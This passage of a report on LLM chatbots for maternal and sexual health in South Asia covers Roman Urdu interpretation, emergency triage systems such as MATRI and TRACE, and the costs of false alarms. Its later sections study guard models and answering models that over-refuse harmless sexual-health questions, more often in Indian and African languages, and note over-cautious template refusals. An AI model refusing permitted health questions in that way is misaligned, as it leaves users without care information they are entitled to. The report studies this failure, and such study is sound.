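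The researchers then wrote 71 prompts in Roman Urdu (Urdu typed in Latin letters), in a patient's words. They told five language models to act as a gynaecologist in a public hospital, give the medical term and reply in simple Roman Urdu. They marked each interpretation right or wrong and averaged the marks. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.82, GPT-4o about 0.81, GPT-OSS 0.56, Gemma 3 0.32 and LLaMA 3.2 0.16. A practising gynaecologist then rated the best three, giving GPT-4o 0.89, Claude 0.82 and GPT-OSS 0.68.

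Humayun and colleagues consider the high scores inflated because a model got full credit for finding one plausible meaning. Asked about "rasoli", the models typically explained fibroids and left out the other possibilities, such as an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can kill a woman if it ruptures. An answer about fibroids could keep a woman with an ectopic pregnancy at home, yet it would count as correct. The three best models also interpreted pain in the "urine area" as a urinary infection, although women often use that phrase for the vagina.

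The question "Is the child normal?" shows another weakness in the average score. The woman was asking how she would give birth. All the models misinterpreted it, but this lowered each score by only one mark out of 71. One doctor said that patients often ask this question and that inexperienced colleagues also think it is about the baby's health. A chatbot could therefore score 0.82 on the list and still misread a question that comes up every day.

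The gynaecologist gave higher marks than the researchers partly because she accepted more interpretations of the questions. Throughout the interviews, "baby has sugar" referred to the mother's diabetes in pregnancy, so the researchers rejected an answer about low blood sugar in the newborn. The gynaecologist accepted both meanings because diabetes in pregnancy can lead to low blood sugar in the newborn.

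These scores do not measure how often a rural chatbot would misunderstand its users. The researchers chose the prompts because they were indirect. They also worked at one city hospital, where staff already struggled to understand patients who spoke only Punjabi or Pashto. Villages elsewhere will have expressions that are not on the list.

### What romanised text costs

Many users type their language in Latin letters (romanised text) and mix in English words (code-mixed text). *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a paper on a menstrual-health chatbot, illustrates both. "Kaam asaan hai" is Roman Urdu for "the task is easy", and "kaam easy hai" is the code-mixed version. Spelling is not standardised, and the paper's examples spell one verb as both "karoon" and "karun".

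*Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on triage using 3,153 real WhatsApp messages about pregnancy and newborn care from an Indian charity. The messages were in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi or Nepali. Romanised text made up 83% of the charity's Hindi messages and 73% of its Telugu ones. Eight language models labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too unclear to decide, and the researchers compared these labels with those of human annotators.

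They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A system with 80% recall and 40% precision has an F1 of 53 points (2 × 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 1.2 = 0.53), while the ordinary average would be 60. F1 is closer to the lower number, so a system cannot get a high score by flagging everything. Khullar and colleagues calculated F1 for each of the three labels and averaged the results, giving more weight to labels that applied to more messages.

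All eight models did worst on romanised text. Averaged across languages, the better models scored between one and eight points lower on it than on messages in the language's own script. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 78.5 to 75.9, and Qwen3-80B from 78.2 to 70.5. The largest drop was 24 points, for one model in Nepali.

This loss came more from harmless messages than from missed emergencies. On average, four of the best models called 12.8% of harmless messages too unclear in native script and 25.2% in romanised text, while the share of emergencies they recognised fell only from 66.8% to 65.4%. One romanised Hindi message asked what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o recognised it as a general inquiry but still labelled it too vague to classify. In a working chatbot, such a label could lead to over-refusal or a needless follow-up question.

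People who type in Latin letters might simply send harder messages. To check, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o write 453 test conversations in both scripts with the same medical content. The average gap was still 5.4 points, although GPT-4o's spelling is probably tidier than real users'.

The cause of labelling errors varied by language. An LLM judge assessed one smaller model's reasoning behind each wrong label. In 73% of the errors on real romanised Hindi messages, the model had interpreted the message correctly but chosen the wrong label. In Kannada, it had misinterpreted the message in 81% of errors. Better triage instructions may therefore help with Hindi, while Kannada needs a model that can interpret the text.

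Khullar and colleagues also estimate that the gap could cause nearly two million extra triage errors at the charity. They multiply the 41 million people its programmes have reached by the 56% of messages that are romanised and by an average penalty of 8.6%. This assumes that a loss in F1 means an equal rise in errors and that everyone reached would send a message, so the measured gaps are more reliable.

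### Newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, but nobody seems to have repeated the Lahore test on them. The closest recent evidence is about how they write. In Lahore, the weaker models sometimes switched to Telugu or Russian letters, and Claude occasionally inserted Hindi letters, which many readers of Roman Urdu could not read.

*The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) checked romanised versions of 142 general-interest replies for native-script characters. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made no such errors in Hindi and few in Telugu and Kannada. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, put Telugu script into 17% of its Telugu replies. Native speakers gave GPT-5.5 a score of 10.7 out of 12 and Claude 9.3 on a small sample that deliberately included many difficult cases. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) found the reverse problem in Urdu, where models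 put Latin, Hindi and other foreign letters inside words written in Urdu script.

Recent models read plain Hindi well. In tests by Dalmia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 handled 99.8% of the answers when given correct transcripts. But those answers were names, dates and phone numbers, so the result is little evidence of whether the model would ask what a woman means by "rasoli".

### Choosing a remedy

Operators can combine several remedies, which differ in what they cost.

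| Remedy | Delay | Money | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local word list | Almost none | Staff time to collect and update terms | A fixed meaning where a term has several |
| Translating the question before the search | One more model call | A fee for each message | Lost euphemisms, and so the wrong passages |
| Translating only the answer, after the search | One more model call | The same fee, plus multilingual search software | Relevant passages missed, or formal words that users do not know |
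| A model that works in the original language | None from translation | Often a higher price per message | Poor results in smaller languages |
| Clarifying question | One more exchange with the user | Another model call | Users who give up or misunderstand the question |

Among the models in *FormBharo* that were accurate and fast enough for the first stage of the phone service, the cheapest cost 0.11 US cents per turn. The fastest cost 0.8 cents and answered within 1.75 seconds 95% of the time. An extra call to one of these models for each of 1,000 messages a day would therefore cost about $1 to $8 a day. Even two seconds of silence can matter on the phone, so the service plays a short acknowledgement while the caller waits.

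A word list costs little to run, and staff can add a new expression without retraining the model. The list has to record every meaning of a term, because outside a maternity ward "small operation" refers to any minor surgery. It will also never be complete. Two Lahore doctors had heard patients call white discharge "fat", but others did not recognise the term.

Vocabulary can also help repair transcripts. *MedSpeak* (2026) used a map of medical terms and their pronunciations to correct transcripts of spoken medical questions. In anatomy and virology, it reduced the word error rate by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points more than the next-best method. But Chauhan and colleagues found that language knowledge alone could not fix the errors on rural calls, because the software had misrecognised the sounds themselves.

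Translating a question before the search lets an operator use English medical documents, as Myna's test chatbot did. If the translation is wrong, however, the search finds the wrong passages and the model bases its answer on them. Searching with the user's own words avoids that error, but the software must then match "meeting the husband" to an English page about sex. Khullar and colleagues tested translation for triage, not search, so their study does not show which approach is better. Giving the model both the original question and the translation is a sensible precaution.

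In either case, the chatbot should reply in everyday words. Humayun and colleagues found a formal Urdu term for the vagina in the instructions for a common vaginal cream, and none of the 15 gynaecologists they asked recognised it. A textbook translation would not help a patient if her doctor could not understand it.

Converting romanised messages back to their own script raised GPT-4o's F1 from 75.9 to 80.1, while translating them into English raised it to 78.9. But when Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert each message and reason about it in a single step, its F1 rose while the share of emergencies it found in romanised messages fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. An operator judging by F1 alone would have adopted this change and missed more women in danger.

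Converting only the messages that the model had first labelled "too unclear" gave better results. GPT-4o's F1 rose to 82.5 and the model found 69.3% of emergencies, while only about a quarter of all messages needed the extra step. This method cannot lose an emergency the model has already found, because the first label stands unless it is "too unclear".

Messages already in native script are usually better left untranslated, since translation into English lowered F1 by 0.6 points for GPT-4o and 3.1 for Qwen3-80B. Some models can process speech directly, without a transcript. In a contest that E and colleagues ran, one such model identified conversation topics better than a system that transcribed the speech first. The two entries used different language models, so the advantage may not come from skipping the transcript. Operators would still need a transcript to check which words the chatbot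 had recognized.

Of the remedies discussed here, only clarifying questions let the woman explain what she meant. Humayun and colleagues recommend them but did not test them. The user may give up or lose her connection at each extra question, so the chatbot should ask only when the possible meanings need different answers. It can use her own words, as the Lahore doctors do when they ask about bleeding "after meeting your husband", so that the word she avoided does not appear on a shared phone. If one possible meaning is dangerous, the chatbot should include a warning with the question in case she never replies. For example, when it asks a woman what she means by "rasoli", it should also tell her that severe pain with a late period needs urgent care.

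## Detecting emergencies: missed cases and false alarms

After interpreting a woman's message, a chatbot must determine whether she needs immediate care. Operators build this triage step in three ways. They can use an LLM to classify the message directly. They can write fixed rules that flag danger phrases, and add software that flags messages resembling a known emergency. Or they can use an LLM to list the symptoms, then apply clinicians' rules to them. The best evidence from real users comes from maternal and newborn care in India, so a sexual health service would have to define its own danger signs and repeat the tests.

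### Letting a language model decide

Asking an LLM for a label takes the least work. The operator writes a list of danger signs, and the model compares each message with it. In tests of this method by Khullar and colleagues, four of the best models missed about a third of the emergencies. The instructions told the models to choose "emergency" over "too unclear" when in doubt, but they still labelled 21.2% of the emergencies in native script and 15.3% of those in romanised text as harmless. This error is worse than labelling an emergency "too unclear", which can still lead to a follow-up question. In an early trial on 500 messages, the models found more emergencies when they gave the label directly than when they reasoned step by step.

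Models also differ in which mistake they tend to make. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, rebuilt conversations from real exchanges between patients and clinicians and tested 11 models at 269 points in them. The models had a short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do next. These are the results for three of them:

| Model | Urgent cases missed (of 51) | Sent to a clinician without need (of 123) |
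|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 (9.8%) | 70 (56.9%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 (23.5%) | 43 (35.0%) |
| Gemini Pro | 19 (37.3%) | 18 (14.6%) |

An operator who looked only at missed cases would choose GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 also recommended seeing a clinician to more than half of the people who did not need one or had not yet given enough information to tell. Many of these errors came from not asking for more information. When asking was the right step, the 11 models did so only 33.5% of the time.

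Published miss rates depend heavily on the test. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that OpenAI's consumer health tool underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 replies to emergencies. But the replies covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors involved the asthma attack.

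In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same emergencies to six other models. The models missed 17% when they had to pick one of four options, as in the original test, and 50% when they answered a patient-style message in their own words. In every miss of the second kind, the model advised getting care the same day, which was rated as too slow. That advice could be dangerous for a woman who is bleeding heavily, but it is not advice to stay at home.

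Two other results from Ramaswamy and colleagues could matter more in a village. In borderline cases, adding a remark from family or friends that played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of all changes were towards less urgent care. A woman whose mother-in-law told her that bleeding is normal may well repeat this to the chatbot.

The tool also responded inconsistently to suicidal thoughts. A crisis banner appeared in all 16 replies when a man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same message included normal laboratory results.

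A model's stated confidence is a poor basis for deciding which cases to send to a nurse. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, a 2026 test of psychiatric emergencies, the chatbots underestimated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time, so referring only low-confidence cases would have missed all 23.

### MATRI: fixed rules first, then a language model

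A fixed rule treats the same words the same way every time. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a maternal-health chatbot that applies such rules before an LLM writes anything. Carnegie Mellon University developed it with Indian clinical partners and Nivi, a company that runs a WhatsApp health service in India and has been piloting the chatbot there. The chatbot works in English, Hindi and Assamese, replies to users directly, and checks each message in four steps.

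1. Life stage. The software looks for phrases such as "weeks pregnant", "since delivery" or "C-section" to tell whether the message concerns pregnancy, the weeks after birth or a newborn. If Nivi's records already give the week of pregnancy, it uses them. If it finds no clue, it assumes that the user is pregnant.
2. Rules. Six groups of phrases signal an emergency: suicidal thoughts, domestic violence, heavy bleeding, seizures, chest pain or breathlessness, and signs of dangerously high blood pressure. Four more groups call for care the same day, including reduced movement of the baby and a breast infection with fever.
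3. Negation. Before a rule takes effect, the software checks the 50 characters before the phrase for "not", "no", "never", "without" or "denies". "I have no chest pain" therefore raises no alarm.
4. Similarity. If no rule applies, the software compares an English translation of the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms.

The negation check can also cancel a real alarm. In "The pain is not going away and I have heavy bleeding", the word "not" comes 26 characters before "heavy bleeding". Under the rule as published, the software would ignore the bleeding, and a later step would have to catch it.

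For the similarity step, a small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software then calculates the cosine similarity of the message's vector *a* and each symptom's vector *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. A score near 1 means the texts are very close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. MATRI treats a highest score of 0.50 or more as an emergency and one from 0.30 to just under 0.50 as a need for same-day care. Suppose a woman writes that her clothes have been soaked red since morning, and her message contains none of the rule phrases. If its highest score is 0.56, against "heavy bleeding", she gets the emergency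 reply. At 0.41 she gets the same-day reply, and at 0.22 MATRI treats her message as an ordinary question.

These thresholds measure how closely the wording matches, not how ill the patient is. A description of a haemorrhage can score 0.41 because its wording is unusual, and the software then treats the case as less urgent. Local expressions, such as those from Lahore, are likely to cause this problem, especially when translated literally.

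When MATRI detects an emergency, it sends a template that tells the user to seek emergency care or gives a helpline number. If the message isn't flagged as an emergency, an LLM writes an answer from approved documents, which must begin with an urgency label. The software checks the label and replaces the answer with the emergency template if the label indicates an emergency. The first templates were only in English, which would have been little use to someone who reads only Assamese, and the team concluded that it needed versions in local languages.

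### How well MATRI caught emergencies

Clinical partners wrote 150 patient profiles, and the team turned them into questions in each of the three languages, giving 450 evaluations. MATRI flagged 239 of the 270 cases that needed care, a recall of 88.5%. It also flagged 24 of the 180 that did not need it, so its precision was 90.9% (239 of 263). Recall was highest in English, at 91.1%, and lowest in Assamese, at 85.6%.

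MATRI flagged 131 of 135 immediate emergencies (97%) but only 108 of 135 less obvious, same-day cases (80%). It labelled 14 of those 131 emergencies as same-day cases, so it told the user to go for care at once in only 117 of the 135 immediate emergencies (87%).

The rules and similarity scores produced only 103 of the 263 escalations, fewer than MATRI's design would lead one to expect. The other 160 came only after the LLM had written its answer and label. Even if all 103 were correct, the rules and similarity matching alone would have found only 38% of the 270 cases needing care. An operator who copied MATRI's rules but left out the check after the LLM's answer would probably miss most of these cases.

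Three maternal-health experts also reviewed MATRI's decisions to give template answers to 17 of 781 real questions from Nivi's users. They agreed with 15 of the decisions, including all four emergency escalations. The other two were over-cautious refusals. The experts did not review the other 764 questions, so the review cannot show how many of those were emergencies.

A sexual health service could not use these rules unchanged. None of the ten groups covers rape or a burst condom, after which a user may urgently need emergency contraception or preventive HIV treatment. Messages about these events resemble MATRI's same-day cases, its weakest category, because the user may feel well. The assumption that an unknown user is pregnant would also be wrong for many users, including teenagers asking about their periods.

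### TRACE: a language model lists symptoms and rules decide

The non-profit Noora Health trains families in Indian hospitals to care for mothers and newborns at home. Its nurses then answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. At first, an LLM flagged emergencies for them using a list of danger signs. Staff had to read the LLM's reasoning one message at a time to find out why it had made a mistake, and repeat the whole evaluation after every change to its instructions.

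*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, called TRACE. Clinicians gave it 231 rules and a vocabulary of 184 symptoms, with 745 ways patients describe them. Of the rules, 141 require only one symptom, such as a seizure. The other 90 also require a second symptom or a fact about the patient. For example, burning urination in pregnancy counts as an emergency only with fever.

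Suppose a woman eight months pregnant types "bachcha move nahi kar raha".

1. An LLM translates the message into English: "the baby is not moving".
2. The LLM matches this to the vocabulary and returns the symptom "reduced fetal movement".
3. Noora's records show that she is in antenatal care and give her due date, which places her in the third trimester.
4. The rule for antenatal patients makes reduced fetal movement an emergency in the second or third trimester, so the system flags the message for a nurse.

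In the first trimester, when a mother cannot yet feel her baby move, the same words would not be cause for alarm. The result therefore depends on her records, and an outdated due date may lead the system to apply the wrong rule even if the LLM interprets the message correctly.

Because the steps are separate, staff can find the one that failed. One message reported a pregnant woman's blood pressure of 167. The LLM correctly extracted "severe hypertension", but the relevant rule covered only women enrolled as having high-risk pregnancies, and this user was enrolled for general health, so clinicians had to widen the rule. In another case, someone asked what to do about swelling on an unborn baby's lungs, and the LLM wrongly recorded that the mother had difficulty breathing. Engineers had to fix this false alarm because the rules were sound.

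### What the rules and the split each added

Jagga and colleagues compared the designs on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. All the designs used the same LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same translations. The counts in this table are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| System | Emergencies found (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
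| LLM with a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 | 0.565 | 0.654 |
| LLM with the clinicians' rules in its instructions | 123 | 87 | 0.837 | 0.586 |
| TRACE | 119 | 73 | 0.810 | 0.620 |

The clinicians' rules produced the gain. An LLM that was given the rules but still made the decision itself found 40 more emergencies than the list of danger signs did. Compared with that LLM, a system that split the work between an LLM and a rule engine found four fewer emergencies and raised 14 fewer false alarms, but both differences could be due to chance. The split makes it possible to trace and correct mistakes, and costs about one and a half times as much per message. A small charity could start by writing down its clinicians' rules and putting them in the LLM's instructions.

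The rules also raised more false alarms than the old list. Some of these are matters of judgement, since two clinicians who labelled every message independently agreed on only 83% of them. TRACE was least precise for women who had recently given birth, and about half of its flags for them were wrong. One rule, for example, treated any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency.

### Why nurses objected to so few flags

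Noora put TRACE into service in June 2026. Since then, TRACE has triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%). Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as excessive, which implies a precision of about 0.82. Precision on the test messages was 0.62, meaning clinicians had rejected 38% of the flags.

Part of the difference is probably real, because everyday messages seem easier than the test messages. In the test, TRACE wrongly flagged 73 of 280 harmless messages, or 26%. If it did the same in service, it would flag at least 26% of all messages, even if none were emergencies. It flags 18.7%, so its false-alarm rate must be lower with everyday messages. Clinicians have also added 48 rules since the launch, though new rules are more likely to catch missed emergencies than to remove false alarms.

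The rest of the difference may come from how nurses review flags. The clinicians who labelled the test messages applied Noora's protocol, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. Nurses work under time pressure, and a wrong flag counts as correct if the nurse leaves it uncorrected. Nurses also take a personal risk when they overrule an emergency warning, but not when they accept one. But a nurse can question the patient and may discover that a vague message did describe an emergency.

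Jagga and colleagues call the nurses' corrections a noisy signal and plan to check them. They also report that nurses have not noted more missed emergencies than before. This is limited evidence that TRACE isn't missing more, since a nurse who trusts the system may read unflagged messages less closely. Clinicians could settle whether the corrections are reliable and whether emergencies are being missed by labelling a random sample of flagged and unflagged messages without seeing TRACE's decisions.

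More false alarms are acceptable from TRACE than from MATRI because TRACE advises nurses and never addresses patients. A false alarm from TRACE takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and the nurse can correct it before the family hears of it, whereas a false alarm from MATRI may have a family looking for a car before anyone corrects it.

### How rare emergencies change the figures

A system's precision also depends on how common emergencies are (the base rate). In MATRI's test, 60% of the cases needed care. That share will be much lower in a service that mostly answers questions about diet and periods.

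Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages are emergencies and that MATRI performs as it did in the test. It catches 88.5% of the 50, which is about 44, and misses 6. It also wrongly flags 13.3% of the other 950, which is about 127. Of the 171 flagged messages, only 44 are emergencies, so precision falls from 91% to about 26%. For any base rate *b*:

precision = (recall × *b*) ÷ (recall × *b* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *b*))

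| Emergencies per 1,000 messages | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (as in the test) | 531 | 69 | 53 | 91% |
| 200 | 177 | 23 | 107 | 62% |
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 127 | 26% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 132 | 6% |

The software performs equally well in every row. At 50 emergencies per 1,000 messages, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 13.3% to about 4.7%, with no loss of recall, for half of its flags to be correct.

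The figure of 127 is probably too high for MATRI's users. At a false-alarm rate of 13.3%, their 781 real questions would have produced about 100 false alarms, but only 17 led to any template answer. The experts who wrote the test profiles probably included harmless cases that looked serious, while many real questions are routine. An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary messages from its own users. A few hundred are enough for a rough estimate because most messages are harmless. Measuring recall takes far longer, because 1,000 messages might contain only 50 emergencies.

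### What a false alarm costs a family

For a family far from a hospital, a false alarm can mean a day's lost wages, a hired car and a debt. In *Experiences of referral with an obstetric emergency*, a study of women at a Ugandan hospital, one woman paid three times the usual taxi fare because the driver expected her to soil the seats. Another patient's mother had to sell a goat. Rural households in India also borrow or sell possessions to pay for hospital care, according to *Understanding out-of-pocket expenditure in India*. These families needed the hospital, but a journey prompted by a false alarm would cost just as much.

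Needless referrals may also make people less willing to go the next time. *Women's experiences and views about costs of seeking malaria chemoprevention* quotes a pregnant woman in rural Tanzania whose clinic sent her to a hospital, where nurses told her the trip had wasted her time and money. She wanted the clinic's staff to have more confidence in their own skills. A chatbot that sent three families to hospital unnecessarily for every one that needed to go could soon become known for wasting people's time and money.

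Many families do not go to hospital even when the danger is real. Nisar, Aboubaker and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-country implementation research initiative to jump-start scale-up of outpatient management*, followed young infants with signs of serious infection at 11 sites in Africa and Asia. Health workers referred 4,217 of them to hospital, and only 18.7% of the families accepted. Acceptance ranged from 2.6% at a site in Nigeria to 90% at one in Maharashtra, India.

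*Caregiver acceptability of the guidelines for managing young infants* reports that hospital referral was not feasible for 160 of 192 families in rural Bangladesh. Health workers said the reasons included cost, household duties and the need for a husband's consent. All these families had seen a health worker in person, so people might be even less likely to act on a chatbot's advice.

A false alarm can also lead a woman with a sexual health problem to give up her privacy unnecessarily. To leave for hospital at night, she may have to tell her husband or in-laws why, and so reveal an abortion or contraceptive use she has kept secret.

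### Setting the threshold

These costs do not justify ignoring uncertain messages. A system should flag a message when the expected harm of staying silent is greater than that of a false alarm. If *p* is the chance that the message is an emergency, *M* the harm of missing one and *F* the harm of a false alarm, it should flag when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a missed emergency counts as 100 points of harm and a wasted trip as 5. The chatbot should then advise travel when the chance of an emergency is above 5 ÷ 105, or about 5%. If the family must sell livestock to make the trip, and a wasted trip counts as 20 points, the threshold rises to about 17%. But distance also makes a missed emergency worse, because a family that sets out late may not arrive in time, so operators should not assume that remote users need fewer alarms.

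The rule applies to each message, and some messages can fall well below the threshold even when average precision is 26%. Lowering MATRI's same-day threshold from 0.30 to 0.25 would add messages that resemble an emergency less than those already flagged, and most of them would probably be false alarms. More sensitive tests create the same problem without AI. *Effect of a labor triage checklist and ultrasound on obstetric referral* reports that when health centres in Uganda added ultrasound to a checklist for women in labour, they found more complications but also referred more women needlessly.

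Reducing the burden of each false alarm avoids some of this trade-off, for example by having a nurse phone the user before the family travels. Suppose nurses called all 171 flagged users in the example, recognised 43 of the 44 emergencies and reassured 80% of the others. About 25 families would then travel needlessly instead of 127, but one more emergency would be missed. For heavy bleeding, a seizure or any other unmistakable sign, the chatbot should tell the user to go immediately, and the nurse can call during the journey.

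If no nurse is available, a chatbot can do part of the nurse's work by asking one well-chosen question. It could ask a woman who reports bleeding how quickly she soaks a pad, and warn her in the same message to leave for care at once if she feels faint. TRACE does not ask such questions, but Noora's nurses are trained to.

The urgency of the reply should also match the danger. In Ibadan, Nigeria, 77% of families accepted referral for a critically ill infant but only 14% did for a less severe infection, according to *Management of possible serious bacterial infection in young infants*. A chatbot that uses the same alarming template for both doesn't help families tell them apart.

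An emergency template should give the name and phone number of the nearest hospital, followed by those of the nearest clinic that can begin treatment, for people who cannot reach the hospital. The World Health Organization recommends treating some infants with serious infections at a local clinic, with antibiotic injections and medicine by mouth, when their families cannot travel further. Nisar and colleagues found that 0.9% of infants with severe but not critical infections died after such treatment, compared with 8.0% of those treated in hospital, who were probably sicker to begin with.

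## Keeping generated answers accurate and within limits

Most messages are not emergencies, and the chatbot has to answer these correctly and within the operator's policy. Operators can use six controls, and most systems combine several.

| Control | What it stops | What it wrongly blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Much off-topic and forbidden content | Questions that resemble a forbidden topic | A longer prompt for every message |
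| Filter on the question | Requests for harmful help | Harmless questions with sexual or alarming words | Another check before the reply |
| Retrieval from approved documents | Some invented or foreign advice | Questions the documents do not cover | Collecting and updating documents |
| Limits on generation | Advice given before the chatbot has the facts it needs | Questions that do not fit the set sequence | More messages per answer |
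| Filter on the answer | Harmful text that earlier controls missed | Correct answers that mention a dose or a sexual act | A wait until the whole reply is ready |
| Template answers | Errors in generated wording | Details specific to the user | Clinicians' and translators' time |

### Instructions in the prompt

MATRI's prompt requires the LLM to answer only from the supplied passages, say when they are not enough, and reply in the language of the question, even if the question mixes two languages. The LLM must not recommend specific drug brands or prescriptions, or help anyone find out or choose the sex of a fetus. It answers off-topic questions with a fixed sentence saying it can only help with pregnancy and maternal health.

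Instructions like these take little work to add, and staff can change them without retraining the model. When Jha and colleagues tested four versions of MATRI on real questions, all four scored 1.01 or 1.02 for avoiding forbidden content, on a scale from 1 (best) to 3. But every version had the instructions, and probably few users asked for anything forbidden, so the scores do not show how much the instructions helped.

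A broad instruction can also cause over-refusal. A model told to avoid the subject of fetal sex might refuse to help a woman whose in-laws are pressing her to abort a girl, even though she is asking for protection.

### Filters on the question

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm. It is more flexible than a list of banned words, which would block many of the questions a sexual health service exists to answer.

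Sexual content is usually one of those categories, and its boundaries can be vague. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) defines its category as sexual content that is exploitative, coercive or inappropriate, particularly if it involves minors. A 15-year-old's question about condoms involves both sex and a minor, so a guard model could misclassify it as exploitation. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that major AI providers moderate sexually explicit material, but that it is unclear how they classify abortion where it is a crime.

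Nobody seems to have published the rate at which guard models block harmless questions about sexual and reproductive health. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested four filters on 1,100 dangerous medical requests and 1,000 harmless questions from American medical exams. Three small guard models blocked more than 90% of the dangerous requests, but also 3.8% to 7.4% of the exam questions. OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 0.2% of the exam questions, but it missed more than half of the dangerous requests. These figures are approximate, because the paper's appendix gives lower false-positive rates for some filters, such as 1.3% for one listed elsewhere at 5.3%.

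As with emergency alarms, even a false-positive rate of a few per cent matters when harmful messages are rare. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 messages are harmful. A filter that catches all five and blocks 7.4% of the rest will also block about 74 harmless messages, or 94% of everything it blocks.

In the same study, a filter removed useful guidance from replies to requests that really were dangerous. Without a filter, one Llama model gave an unsafe reply to 1.6% of these requests. Adding a guard model cut this to 0.1%, but the score for safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The unfiltered model had usually declined and directed the person to proper help, while the filter sent a standard refusal. Someone who asks for a fatal dose needs a crisis line, so operators should replace the standard refusal with a template that includes one.

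False positives can be more common on general text. *Exstill* (2026) reports that current guard models flagged between 9.8% and 29.2% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Those prompts were chosen to be difficult, but many ordinary questions about sex and abortion also resemble harmful prompts.

According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard model can learn to score text as more "unsafe" merely because it is not in Latin script. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes guard models trained for individual Indian languages, which labelled 84.2% of user messages correctly in Hindi and 83.7% in Urdu, compared with 86.4% in English. These averages do not show how many of the errors were harmless messages blocked and how many were harmful messages missed.

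Azime and colleagues distinguish between missing harmful prompts and wrongly flagging safe ones in ten African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Amharic. Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used families of guard models, tended to miss harmful prompts, while most other guard models tended to flag safe ones. Commercial general-purpose models made far fewer errors of both kinds. An operator working in Hausa may therefore do better to use a general-purpose model to label prompts as safe or harmful than to install a specialised filter.

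The models that write the answers can also refuse more often in some languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that a Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, the worst result in its tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), models refused 1.5% to 2.8% of harmless English prompts, and refused more in the Indian language in all 20 comparisons. Newer models can still show this gap. When Azime and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to grade replies, it failed to grade 12 of 350 replies involving harmless English prompts (3.4%) and 40 of 370 involving harmless prompts in African languages (10.8%). Two other recent models graded every reply they were given.

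A filter also takes time, especially if it writes out its reasoning before deciding. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a filter that skips the written reasoning and runs 19.4 times faster than the model it learned from, with similar accuracy. Small filters can be enough if their training fits the language. Azime and colleagues trained one with 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that performed competitively with a filter more than 30 times larger.

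Some users will deliberately try to get around any single control, which is a reason to use several.

Before switching a filter on, an operator can test it on a few hundred real questions and have staff read everything it would have blocked. A filter that flags questions about periods or condoms needs a different threshold or a different use, such as passing messages to a moderator.

### How MATRI finds its evidence

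Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the LLM approved text to work from. MATRI's documents cover maternal and newborn health in India, and its software divides them into short passages. Suppose a woman asks, "I am eight months pregnant and my feet are swollen. What should I do?"

1. Word matching. A method called BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. It works well for exact medical terms and badly for paraphrases.
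2. Meaning-based search. A multilingual model turns the question and the passages into vectors and ranks the passages by similarity. It can match "swollen feet" with "oedema", but it may also return passages that are only loosely related.
3. Combination. Reciprocal rank fusion merges the two lists.
4. Reranking. A slower model called MedCPT, which learned from searches of the medical database PubMed, compares the question with each candidate passage and puts them in a new order.
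5. Generation. The LLM receives the top seven passages and writes its answer from them.

Reciprocal rank fusion uses only each passage's position in the lists, because the two methods' raw scores are on different scales. For each passage:

score = 1 ÷ (60 + rank by words) + 1 ÷ (60 + rank by meaning)

In this invented example, three passages compete:

| Passage | Rank by words | Rank by meaning | Score |
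|---|---|---|---|
| A. Rest with swollen feet raised | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.03252 |
| B. Swelling with a severe headache or blurred vision needs hospital care | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.03227 |
| C. Feet often swell more in hot weather | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.03200 |

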